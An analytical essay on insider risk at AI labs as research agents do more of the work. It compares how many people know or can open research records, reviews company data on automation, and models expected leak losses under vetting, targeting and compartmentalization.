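# Insider risk at AI labs when a few people supervise automated research

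## Background: knowing a technique and being able to open its records

Insider risk is the danger an organization accepts when it trusts people with things it values. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as someone who betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. A compromised insider, more narrowly, is someone with authorized access who passes secrets to an outsider, willingly or under pressure. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state.

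AI companies have faced insider risk for as long as they have had secrets, but research agents now do a good part of their research. These agents are AI systems that plan, run and write up experiments or code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). A supervisor is an employee who sets tasks for such agents and reviews their work, and an infrastructure administrator is one who runs the computers, storage or accounts that hold the agents' records. As agents take over more of the work, fewer people may know any given technique first-hand, while each person who remains may be able to open the records of many projects.

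A hypothetical lab has 40 research projects and 400 researchers, ten to a project. Each researcher knows one project and can open only that project's files. Two infrastructure administrators can open everything because they run the computers. After AI agents take over the experiments, four supervisors oversee ten projects each, and the same two administrators can still open the files of all 40.

### What an algorithmic insight is

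An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. The term comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. The definition excludes the trained model itself (the file of learned numbers, or weights), raw data, and anything already in textbooks. The report also grades defences on a five-level scale.

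One of their public examples is the "Chinchilla" finding, named after the model DeepMind used to demonstrate it in 2022. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a bigger model and more training data. DeepMind found that developers had favored size too heavily, and that a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same computing power. DeepMind published the finding, but if it had kept it secret, a rival could have got most of the benefit by learning only that conclusion and the ratio of training data to model size.

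Insights are hard to guard because people can pass them on in conversation, whereas a thief who wants model weights has to move a very large file past network monitoring. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Council on Foreign Relations audience in March 2025 that many insights are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Others are too long to pass on in conversation, such as a custom training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

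Companies increasingly keep such findings to themselves for commercial reasons, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The paper also says that protecting the findings from theft is probably more neglected than protecting model weights.

### What a research agent leaves behind

In project 17, for example, an agent is looking for a cheaper way to sequence training data. In the old lab, ten people would have argued about the problem at a whiteboard, tried things and written up what worked, but much of what they learned would have stayed in their heads. The agent works almost entirely in text.

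The record begins with the supervisor's instructions: the question, the result to beat, the computing budget and pointers to earlier work. These may contain the idea but little of the method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. The agent then reads the lab's code and older reports, drafts a plan, changes code and runs small experiments, leaving a transcript of what it read, wrote and ran. Each run also leaves its settings, a log and a score. Failed runs leave the same records, which can help a rival avoid repeating those failures.

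The later steps bring in more people. OpenAI's description of its own research process includes testing improvements at scale, catching bugs and misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) during training, and merging winning ideas into a core training run. For project 17, this means large test runs on shared machines, which keep their own logs. If monitoring software flags something odd, a reviewer opens the transcript. The agent writes a report, which the supervisor reads. If the idea works, the code goes into the main run, where people from other projects may see it.

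The agent records are everything in this trail, from the instructions to the final report. Companies have reasons to keep them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The test probably required stored sessions.

The supervisor of project 17 can open its records, since reviewing them is part of the job. Colleagues often can too. In one of the RAND report's worked scenarios, a company has good ordinary security but no access limits between teams, so any employee who logs in can read any team's repository. Staff who check agents for misbehaviour need transcripts from every project, because nobody knows beforehand which agent will misbehave. Infrastructure administrators may never have heard of project 17, but they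 can open its records because they have privileged access, meaning computer rights beyond those of an ordinary user, such as reading other people's files or changing who may read them.

There are also ways around restrictions on who can open a file. Researchers keep local copies, attach files to chat messages and forget old branches of code. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may also reproduce a restricted technique for someone who isn't allowed to open the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this risk among their 44 routes of attack.

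### Carrying it out in the head, or copying the files

Knowing a technique is different from having reach. A person's reach is the share of a lab's sensitive records they can open, whether or not they understand those records.

Suppose one of the ten researchers on the old project 17 takes a job at a rival. The researcher still knows the idea and why it works, and has a feel for what to try next. Closing the researcher's accounts does not remove this knowledge, and the lab's logs would not show it being shared over dinner. Secrets can leak this way without bad intent. Former employees may not recognize that what they know is a company secret, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, and current employees can fall for elicitation, in which an intelligence officer steers a friendly technical chat toward the wanted detail. But the researcher cannot reproduce from memory the exact settings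 of several hundred runs or every line of a long pipeline, and can reveal little about the other 39 projects.

An administrator who has never trained a model, by contrast, can copy the records of project 17 word for word, including failed runs, and then do the same for the rest of the lab. Monitoring software could detect copying on that scale. The administrator also cannot explain why the method works or answer a buyer's follow-up questions, and may not know which of the 40 projects is the $100 million secret and which are dead ends.

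That ignorance may not protect the lab much. A buyer can bring its own experts, and AI models can now help make sense of stolen files. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Stolen files are probably harder to work with, because published code and data are prepared for outsiders, while a lab's internal files are set up for its own machines. But an agent writes down much that a human team would keep in their heads, so its records are probably easier to use without help from someone who understands them.

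Whether the thief knows the training recipe or can open its records, a buyer can't use it without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A buyer who lacks these could still resell the recipe to someone who has them.

### Counting heads in the 40-project lab

The counts below take the lab's access rules at their word.

| | 400 researchers, 2 administrators | 4 supervisors, 2 administrators |
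|---|---|---|
| People who know a given project | 10 | 1 at most |
| People who can open its records | 12 | 3 |
| People who can open at least one project | 402 | 6 |
| Reach of a researcher or supervisor | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Reach of an administrator | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average number of projects open to each person | 1.2 | 20 |

Far fewer people can now open each project's records, but the average person can expose far more projects. The administrators can still open everything, as they always could, but they used to be two people in a staff of 402 and are now a third of everyone with access.

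The figure "1 at most" doesn't account for how useful an outline can be. A supervisor with ten projects may know each only in outline. An outline of a complicated pipeline is not much use to a rival, but for something as compact as the Chinchilla finding, the outline is the whole secret. So a supervisor may leave knowing ten such insights, where a researcher used to leave knowing one.

The comparison also depends heavily on how strictly the old lab limited access. If it had let everyone browse every repository, all 402 people could have opened all 40 projects, and the new arrangement would reduce both the number of people who can open each project and the number of projects the average person can open. But adding three reviewers who read transcripts from all projects to catch misbehaving agents would raise the number of people who can open project 17 from three to six, and the number who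 can open every project from two to five. These counts are minimums because they include only official permissions, and Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them.

### Vetting, walls and second keys

Personnel security is the vetting, monitoring and support an organization uses to reduce the harm its own trusted people may do. Martin and Mercer say its purpose is to ensure that people with access are trustworthy and remain so. Most known insiders formed their intention after they joined, so a check at hiring could not have found it. A lab therefore also has to watch for odd patterns of file access, notice when someone is in trouble, and close accounts promptly when people leave. Martin and Mercer concede that the evidence for many established practices is limited. How much an employer can learn from any test also depends on the base rate,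 which is the share of the tested group who are compromised insiders. With one traitor, the base rate is a quarter of one percent in a group of 402 people and 17 percent in a group of six.

A compartment is a set of information that only named people who need it can open. In the RAND report's running example, a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. With compartments, someone who has access to the recipe writes a summary that answers the question and leaves the recipe out, and the system logs the transfer. In the 40-project lab, the supervisors' portfolios would form four compartments of ten projects each, which would keep each supervisor out of the other thirty projects. Permission settings alone would not keep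 out administrators who can change them, so the lab would have to encrypt each compartment under separate keys and keep those keys from the administrators.

Two-person control requires two authorized people to act together to carry out a sensitive action. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it among the measures for protecting the most sensitive insights. If the lab's two administrators could open project records only jointly, a thief would have to recruit both. But neither could open the records while the other was ill, so the lab would soon want a third administrator or an emergency override, and an override would give a thief another way in. A milder measure, also in the RAND report, is to give an administrator extra rights for one stated task and a short time, and to log their use for review.

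### Two rival answers

One argument is that a smaller staff is easier to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight. Vetting also costs money per head, so the budget for checking 402 people would let the new lab spend 67 times as much on checking each of its six. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It includes vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the field's priority areas, although not among the ten that those experts scored as most important. Such a programme is far easier to imagine for six people than for 400 researchers who expected their workplace to be something like a university.

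The rival answer is that the danger moves to the people with wider access. A bribe that once bought access to one project now buys access to ten, or to all 40 if it goes to an administrator. A foreign intelligence service has only six people to study and can spend much more on each. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also warns that a company's internal models increase the harm a malicious insider can do. Somebody also has to watch the six people, and doing that well requires a good deal of access too.

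Both sides can accept the counts in the table. They disagree about whether closer vetting and monitoring can make each of the six people unlikely enough to betray the lab to offset how much each could take, given that outsiders have strong reason to target those six.

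## Company data: is research knowledge concentrating in fewer people?

The 40-project lab went from 400 researchers to four supervisors in a single step, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported anything close to that. Both companies published figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI agents do. Those figures mostly measure work, but the argument about insider risk depends on how many people know a given technique and how many can open its records.

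### How much of the research agents do

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research the AI does itself, how well people oversee what agents do on the company's systems, and where the computing power goes. The figure Campbell reported comes from the first measure. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, with people still supervising, up from under 1 percent in February.

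Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, which is an obvious weakness, since a Claude model may be too generous to Claude. *When AI builds itself* reports a test for this kind of bias in a different comparison, where a Claude model judged whether Claude or a human researcher had chosen the better next step. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one judge on one task.

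A constant bias couldn't explain the rise. If the raters had reported twice Claude's true share in both months, the true share would still have risen from under half a percent to 13 percent. A growing bias is harder to rule out, because better agents write more convincing reports, and a rater that relies on those reports may mistake good writing for evidence that Claude led the work. The rise is therefore probably real, but the 26 percent figure is uncertain.

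Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Company leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only code that reaches production. Experimental code probably matters more for insider risk, because a new training technique may exist as scripts for weeks before anyone merges it, and those scripts would be worth stealing.

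According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. Use is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If records grow with use, a small group of heavy users already accounts for a large part of the records OpenAI's agents produce.

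One project at Anthropic comes close to the background section's project 17. In work published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents' records therefore contained their findings before any person knew them, though the result may not have been worth stealing, because it did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

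METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has checked some of this from outside. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Readers can't retrace much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to put it together.

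None of these shares translates directly into speed. Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median guess was that AI gave about four times the output, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) gives reasons to distrust such polls. Its review of the company's February risk report found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the question wording and framing, and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them.

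### More work per person, but not clearly fewer people

Judging by OpenAI's ratio, the 40-project lab is a long way off. For four supervisors to replace 400 researchers, agents would have to do the work of the 396 who left, or 99 workdays for each day a supervisor works. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and an agent's day may well be worth less than a person's. A lab that kept all 400 researchers and used agents at OpenAI's rate would have 1,240 agent-workdays on top of its 400 human ones, and could use them to run more projects with the same people.

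Companies seem to get extra work out of agents. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error, supervised by an engineer who thought a human would have needed four years. A project that long would probably never have been started without Claude, so the fixes did not replace the work of a human team.

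A count of research staff over time would answer the question more directly, but the public numbers are a poor substitute for one. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* put Anthropic's workforce at 3,000 in December 2025. That figure covers the whole company, and a single count can't show a trend. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so a count of its researchers would mix supervisors with infrastructure administrators. *AI 2027*, a scenario of automated AI research, forecasts staff numbers, which isn't evidence of what has happened. Work per person has grown very quickly, but these figures don't show whether the number of people doing research has risen or fallen.

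Knowledge of each technique could still concentrate in fewer people. Suppose the hypothetical lab keeps its 400 researchers but gives each one a separate project, with agents replacing the nine human colleagues. The lab now has 400 projects, each known to one researcher instead of ten. Each researcher can open one of the 400 record sets, or 0.25 percent of the total, while the two administrators can still open everything. Three people can therefore open any given project's records, as in the lab with four supervisors, but this lab still has 402 people to vet.

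In this version, which combines parts of both rival answers, the lab has as many people to vet as before because no one has left. An ordinary researcher is no more valuable a target, except that a spy who wants a particular technique now has only one researcher to approach. The danger from administrators grows with the amount of research, since the same two accounts now give access to ten times as many projects.

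There are some signs that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work more on their own. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. At Anthropic, one employee described the old way of working as "a gift economy of small favors between humans" and said each question put to Claude instead of a colleague was a lost chance to collaborate. When researchers stop asking colleagues for help with broken scripts, those colleagues no longer learn about the project that way.

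But AI help also spreads knowledge. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) found that 42 percent of the engineers and researchers it surveyed used Claude every day to understand existing code. Many said they now did work outside their specialty. The security team used it particularly heavily to analyse unfamiliar code. Someone who once needed a week with a project's engineers can now get an explanation in an afternoon, provided the lab's permissions let them read the files (and AI tools may not always respect those permissions). More people could therefore learn a technique by asking AI, even if fewer work on it directly.

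### What supervisors still know

The same study is the fullest public account of how people's understanding changes when Claude does the work. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Staff reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and many described checking the output closely, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences.

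In the transcripts, people intervened less often over six months. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input averaged about 10 in February 2025 and about 21 in August. Over the same period, the number of messages people sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Some interviewees worried that they were learning less. A person who debugs a hard problem alone learns how the whole system works by reading documentation and code, much of it irrelevant to the problem, and misses this when Claude goes straight to the fault. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them in conversation, but now has to ask the AI. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skill to supervise Claude and may lose that skill by relying on it. Others were relaxed about this. Some practised without AI to keep sharp, and one said that lost skills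 could come back if needed.

Anthropic acknowledges the study's limits. About half of the respondents answered a general post on internal channels, and the rest were recruited through direct messages to 207 people, 31 percent of whom replied. People with strong views on Claude may therefore be overrepresented. The answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents were rating their employer's product. The questions were also about coding in general and didn't test whether anyone could explain a secret technique from memory.

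The data is also old. In the summer of 2025, staff still wrote much of their code themselves. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had written none for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One remark is weak evidence, but on such days that employee would have little to tell a foreign intelligence officer about their own work.

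People still make most of the larger decisions, however. Anthropic's staff told interviewers in 2025 that they rarely gave Claude strategic thinking or design choices that depended on "taste", although they expected that to change. In OpenAI's data for August 2026, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. A supervisor who sets the question, corrects the agent halfway and reads the result will usually know what the idea was and whether it worked, but not details such as which settings mattered and why an earlier version failed.

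If staff no longer know the details of the research, a long training pipeline is much better protected from leaks by word of mouth than a short result like the Chinchilla finding. So the shift to agents probably reduces these leaks least for the insights that are easiest to pass on.

How carefully supervisors check the work also affects what they know. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional software developers, links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a loss of comprehension and sense of ownership. The study also found that shared team conventions can help developers understand code. If everyone on a team structures code the same way, a member can follow code they haven't written or fully checked. A lab could get the same benefit by having all its agents write reports to one template. This would help a supervisor keep up with ten projects, but it would also make the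 reports easier for a thief to understand.

Randomized trials can measure skills without relying on people's judgments of their own abilities. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. In one, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. In another, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most of the qualities measured. It seems to matter who does the practising. In an automated lab the agent practises and the human evaluates, the reverse of the second trial. However, the review cautions that these trials assigned people to different tools or kinds of feedback and at most partly observed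 how they divided the thinking with the AI, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. Those who had help understood the library less well afterwards. Because the help was assigned at random, a trial like this can show that AI assistance caused the difference, which Anthropic's survey can't.

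Research supervisors are in a very different situation. Even a good programmer is a beginner when learning a new library, while a supervisor usually knows the field already and needs to fit one new result into it. Supervisors also spend weeks on a project and have to defend its results to colleagues, who will ask why it works. Leaking a technique also takes less knowledge than passing a test on how to use a library. A supervisor needs to remember only what the lab tried and roughly how much it helped, which is possible even for someone who would fail any test on the code.

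In a more relevant experiment, a lab would ask the supervisor of each finished project to explain the technique, without access to the records, to a competent team that had never seen it. The team would then try to reproduce the gain. Researchers who had done similar projects by hand would also explain their techniques to such a team, and the difference in results would measure how much less a supervisor of agents can reveal. The lab could repeat the test six months later, because what people can reveal after leaving depends on how much they still remember. The whole test could be run in-house, on secrets the receiving team was already cleared to know.

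### What inside knowledge is worth

*How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates the value of what an employee learns from the job. In it, Buck and Anders compare working at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, to having a crystal ball that reveals everything Buck would know some number of months in the future. Buck guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed what he would know about two and a half months ahead.

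Buck reached this by considering three kinds of inside knowledge: safety work and how companies handle it, what new models can do, and advances in algorithms and model design. Some company employees were also asked, and their median answer was similar, though Buck notes that this was not a formal survey and would like someone to do one. Buck is a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and talks to company staff all the time, and some of them volunteer what seem to be leaks of important proprietary information. An outsider without those contacts would therefore gain more from the job.

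The estimate doesn't measure the head start a thief would get from stealing a lab's algorithmic insights, because Buck was asking what would help make AI go well. On that question, Buck ranked algorithms as historically the least important of the three, but a rival company would probably rank them first. Buck gives one reason to think the secrets have only modest commercial value too, which is that models with openly published weights aren't far behind closed ones. But according to a footnote to the post, developers probably trained many open models partly on the output of closed models, so the open models may be further behind in technique than they look.

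Past secrets have lasted for very different lengths of time. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its o1 reasoning model secret for about ten months. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew of the Chinchilla finding before DeepMind published it, so it was less of a secret than it appears. An average of two and a half months could reflect one technique that puts its owner most of a year ahead and many others that rivals already have.

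Buck expects the insider's advantage to shrink at first, because competition forces companies to release new models quickly. It could then grow sharply if one company used AI to pull so far ahead that it no longer needed to release its best models. Faster research would also increase the progress contained in a two-and-a-half-month lead, to five months at the old pace if research sped up twofold and to more than two years if it sped up tenfold. Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup is still below twofold. A lab that passed tenfold would have far more to lose from each compromised insider, even if the insider's lead in months stayed the same.

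Buck says in the post that a technical employee probably knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and an outside researcher like Buck doesn't, despite some compartments. This is hard to reconcile with the 40-project lab, where a researcher knows only one project. Buck is describing safety-relevant knowledge, much of which people pick up in conversation, so the employee can't necessarily open half the files. But if real labs have been this open, they may be more like the version of the old lab where everyone could browse every repository than the strict version in the table.

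### The missing count of who can open the records

Neither Anthropic's three measures nor OpenAI's post on research acceleration shows how many people can open agent records. The companies' publications do show that some people or systems have access across many projects. For the 2025 staff study, Anthropic's researchers analysed the 200,000 transcripts with a tool designed to preserve privacy, which may have kept them from reading individual sessions. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. Whoever runs these systems can presumably change what the systems can read.

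Outside oversight will increase the number of people with wide access to sensitive material. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. METR's work shows the value of this, but the evaluators will work for other organizations. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, it said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers," which METR's staff had already seen.

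Access can also change within days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into higher-security research environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to the affected training workloads for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to work on other models. The move might have made a July count of people with access wrong by the middle of August, but OpenAI did not say how many people could enter the new environments or whether the records of earlier Astra work moved there too.

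To show whether access is concentrating, a lab would have to publish at least these figures, at regular intervals and on definitions that stay the same:

- how many people can open the agent records of at least one research project, and how many can open all of them, with supervisors, infrastructure administrators, safety reviewers, contractors and outside evaluators counted separately
- the median and the highest reach within each of those groups
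- how many people opened records outside their own projects in the past quarter, whatever their permissions allowed
- how many can give themselves or others more access, including through emergency accounts
- how many research projects there are, and how many people work on a typical one
- how long the lab keeps agent records, since a person's reach grows with every old project that stays on the system

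The second figure, reach, is a share, so it could fall even as a supervisor gains access to more secrets than ever, for example if the lab's agents produce ten times as many records. The lab would need to report the number of projects along with the percentage.

A lab could reasonably hesitate to publish exact numbers. If it announced that exactly five people could open all its records, a foreign intelligence service would know how many people to look for. The lab could instead publish ranges, such as "fewer than 20", and show the exact numbers to an auditor or a government agency. Ranges would be enough to distinguish a lab where a handful of people can open all the records from one where several hundred can.

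## Models and forecasts: fewer insiders, each with wider access

A simple probability model shows why it matters how many people can open a lab's records. Its inputs are N, the number of people with access; p, the chance that any one of them is a compromised insider; and a, how much of the records each person can open. The initial assumptions are that everyone has the same p and a, that one person's betrayal doesn't make anyone else's more likely, and that each person has access to a random selection of the records.

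### From one traitor to the share of records lost

The expected number of compromised insiders is N × p. With 1,000 people and an assumed p of 0.5 percent, that is five.

To find the chance of at least one, it is easiest to start with the chance of none. Each person is loyal with probability 1 − p, so all N are loyal with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and

chance of at least one compromised insider = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

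For 1,000 people this comes to 99 percent.

The expected loss takes one more step. Take a single record, such as a settings file from project 17. A given person exposes it only if that person is compromised and can also open it, which has probability p × a. The file stays secret if none of the N people exposes it. Every record faces the same odds, so the chance of losing this one is also the share of all records the lab can expect to lose:

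expected share of records lost = 1 − (1 − pa)ᴺ

One lab might have 1,000 people who can each open 5 percent of its records, while another has 100 people who can each open 50 percent.

| p = 0.5% in both labs | 1,000 people, 5% reach | 100 people, 50% reach |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised insiders | 5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 99% | 39% |
| Share of records each one can take | 5% | 50% |
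| Average number of people who can open a given record | 50 | 50 |
| Expected share of records lost | 22% | 22% |

The expected losses match because N × a, the average number of people who can open a given record, is 50 in both labs. As long as p × a is small, the expected loss depends almost entirely on that number and on p. Cutting staff therefore reduces the expected loss only if it also reduces the average number of people who can open each record.

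The 40-project lab did reduce that number, from 12 people to 3. At the same p, its expected loss falls from 5.8 percent of records to 1.5 percent. The chance that at least one of its two administrators, who can each take all the records, is compromised stays at 1 percent. That risk accounted for about a sixth of the expected loss before the change and two thirds after it.

### When one large leak is enough

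Two labs with the same average loss can face very different risks. The lab of 1,000 will almost certainly lose some records to an insider, but probably not a majority of them. The lab of 100 has a 61 percent chance of losing none, but any loss would be at least half of its records.

Suppose a rival can catch up only by getting half of the records, because the pieces of a training pipeline are of little use separately. At the larger lab, that would take about 14 compromised insiders, since some of the records they took would overlap. With five expected, the chance of 14 or more is about one in 1,500. At the smaller lab, one compromised insider would be enough, and the chance of at least one is 39 percent. Under this assumption, a lab would be far safer with many people who each see little.

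By contrast, a lab whose main government customer would leave after any breach, however small, should prefer the smaller staff, which has a 39 percent chance of a breach, compared with 99 percent for the larger one. If nearly all of a lab's value is in one technique, the two arrangements are equally risky, because the chance of losing any particular record is 22 percent in both.

An insurer covering fifty labs could reasonably plan around the average outcome, but a lab that can't recover from one bad outcome has to consider how likely it is.

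These figures also describe a single moment. If 0.5 percent is instead the share of loyal people who turn each year, a lab of 100 has a 92 percent chance of at least one compromised insider within five years. This may be more realistic, since most known insiders formed their intention after joining.

### How much vetting has to offset targeting

So far p has been the same in both labs. This understates the smaller lab's risk, because a spy service can give each of the lab's 100 people ten times the attention. If that makes each person ten times as likely to be compromised, p rises to 5 percent. The smaller lab then has five expected insiders, as many as the larger lab, but each can take half of the records. The expected loss is 92 percent of the records.

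Better vetting and monitoring reduce p. Let t be the factor by which extra targeting raises p, and v the fraction of would-be compromised insiders who get past the extra checks. The new rate is p × t × v. For small rates, concentrating access leaves the lab better off on average if

t × v < people who could open each record before ÷ people who can open each record now

In the comparison of 1,000 people with 100, the right-hand side is 50 ÷ 50, or 1, so the extra checks have to fully offset the extra targeting. If targeting triples p, the checks have to stop two of every three compromised insiders. If it raises p tenfold, they have to stop nine of every ten. In the 40-project lab, the right-hand side is 12 ÷ 3, or 4. Even with no improvement in vetting, the average loss there would stay below its old level as long as targeting made each person less than four times as likely to be compromised.

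The limit on t × v is very different for a lab that cares about something other than the average. If the lab wants to avoid any leak at all, the smaller staff of 100 is better as long as t × v is below about 10. If losing half of the records would ruin the lab, the smaller staff is better only if t × v is below about 1/700, which means a rate of roughly seven compromised people in a million. No employer could confirm a rate that low on a staff of 100, whatever it learned about v from tests of vetting.

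The economics paper *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a similar problem in criminal gangs. In the model, members cooperate better when they hold information about each other, but the police learn whatever an arrested member knows. In one example, A and B each have a one-in-four chance of arrest and already share their information. C can confide in D or in this pair. The chance that the police catch at least one of the pair is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 44 percent, so C should choose the pair only if D's chance of arrest is higher than that. Each member of a central group therefore has to be much safer than each person outside it.

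Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that firms worried about rivals poaching well-informed staff face the same trade-off, and they mention secrecy in research departments as an example. In their model, the best people to put at the centre are those the police are least likely to catch. An AI lab can choose careful people as supervisors and administrators, but giving them wide access makes them the people a spy most wants to recruit.

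### When everyone can open the same files

Real access overlaps more than random access would, since most researchers need the same core code. If all 100 people in the smaller lab can open the same half of the records, a second traitor can't take anything the first couldn't, and the expected loss falls slightly, from 22 percent to 20 percent. If all 1,000 people in the larger lab can open the same 5 percent, the expected loss falls from 22 percent to 5 percent. Overlap helps the larger lab more because its five expected insiders would all take the same files.

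But the formula gives every record equal value. Everyone probably needs the files that everyone can open, and those files may include the best techniques. If the shared 5 percent contains half of the lab's value, the larger lab is almost certain to lose that half.

Compartments reduce the chance of losing every record at once. In a lab where all 100 people can open every record, that chance is 39 percent. If the lab splits them into two compartments of 50, each with half of the records, each compartment has a 22 percent chance of containing a compromised insider, and the chance that both do is 5 percent. The expected loss also falls, from 39 percent of the records to 22 percent, because fewer people can open each record. Any administrator who can open both compartments restores some of the risk.

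### Fewer people to notice

A smaller team also has fewer people who might notice warning signs. Ten researchers who work together every day may notice that a colleague seems frightened or has started asking about other people's projects. A supervisor who works mainly with agents may have no human colleague close enough to notice. One person is also easier to threaten or bribe than a whole team.

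Suppose each close colleague has a 10 percent chance of noticing a compromised insider and reporting it in time. With nine close colleagues, 39 percent of such insiders would go uncaught. With only three fellow supervisors, 73 percent would, and with no close colleagues, all of them would. Going from nine colleagues to three or none therefore has the same effect as multiplying p by 1.9 to 2.6, and a lab would have to include that factor when it compares vetting with targeting.

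A 10 percent chance that each colleague catches an insider may be too optimistic. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 percent of cases, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour, and the organization ignored it. They also describe a worker at five US nuclear plants who voiced militant views to fellow union members, none of whom apparently reported it. If each colleague has only a 1 percent chance of catching an insider, nine colleagues together have about a 9 percent chance, so losing them reduces a lab's protection only slightly.

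People in a large group may also each leave the reporting to someone else. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding security staff at nuclear sites can backfire. One of Sagan's models takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, which makes a force of six useless. A reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, and a force of six was no longer useless. No public data showed which model was more accurate.

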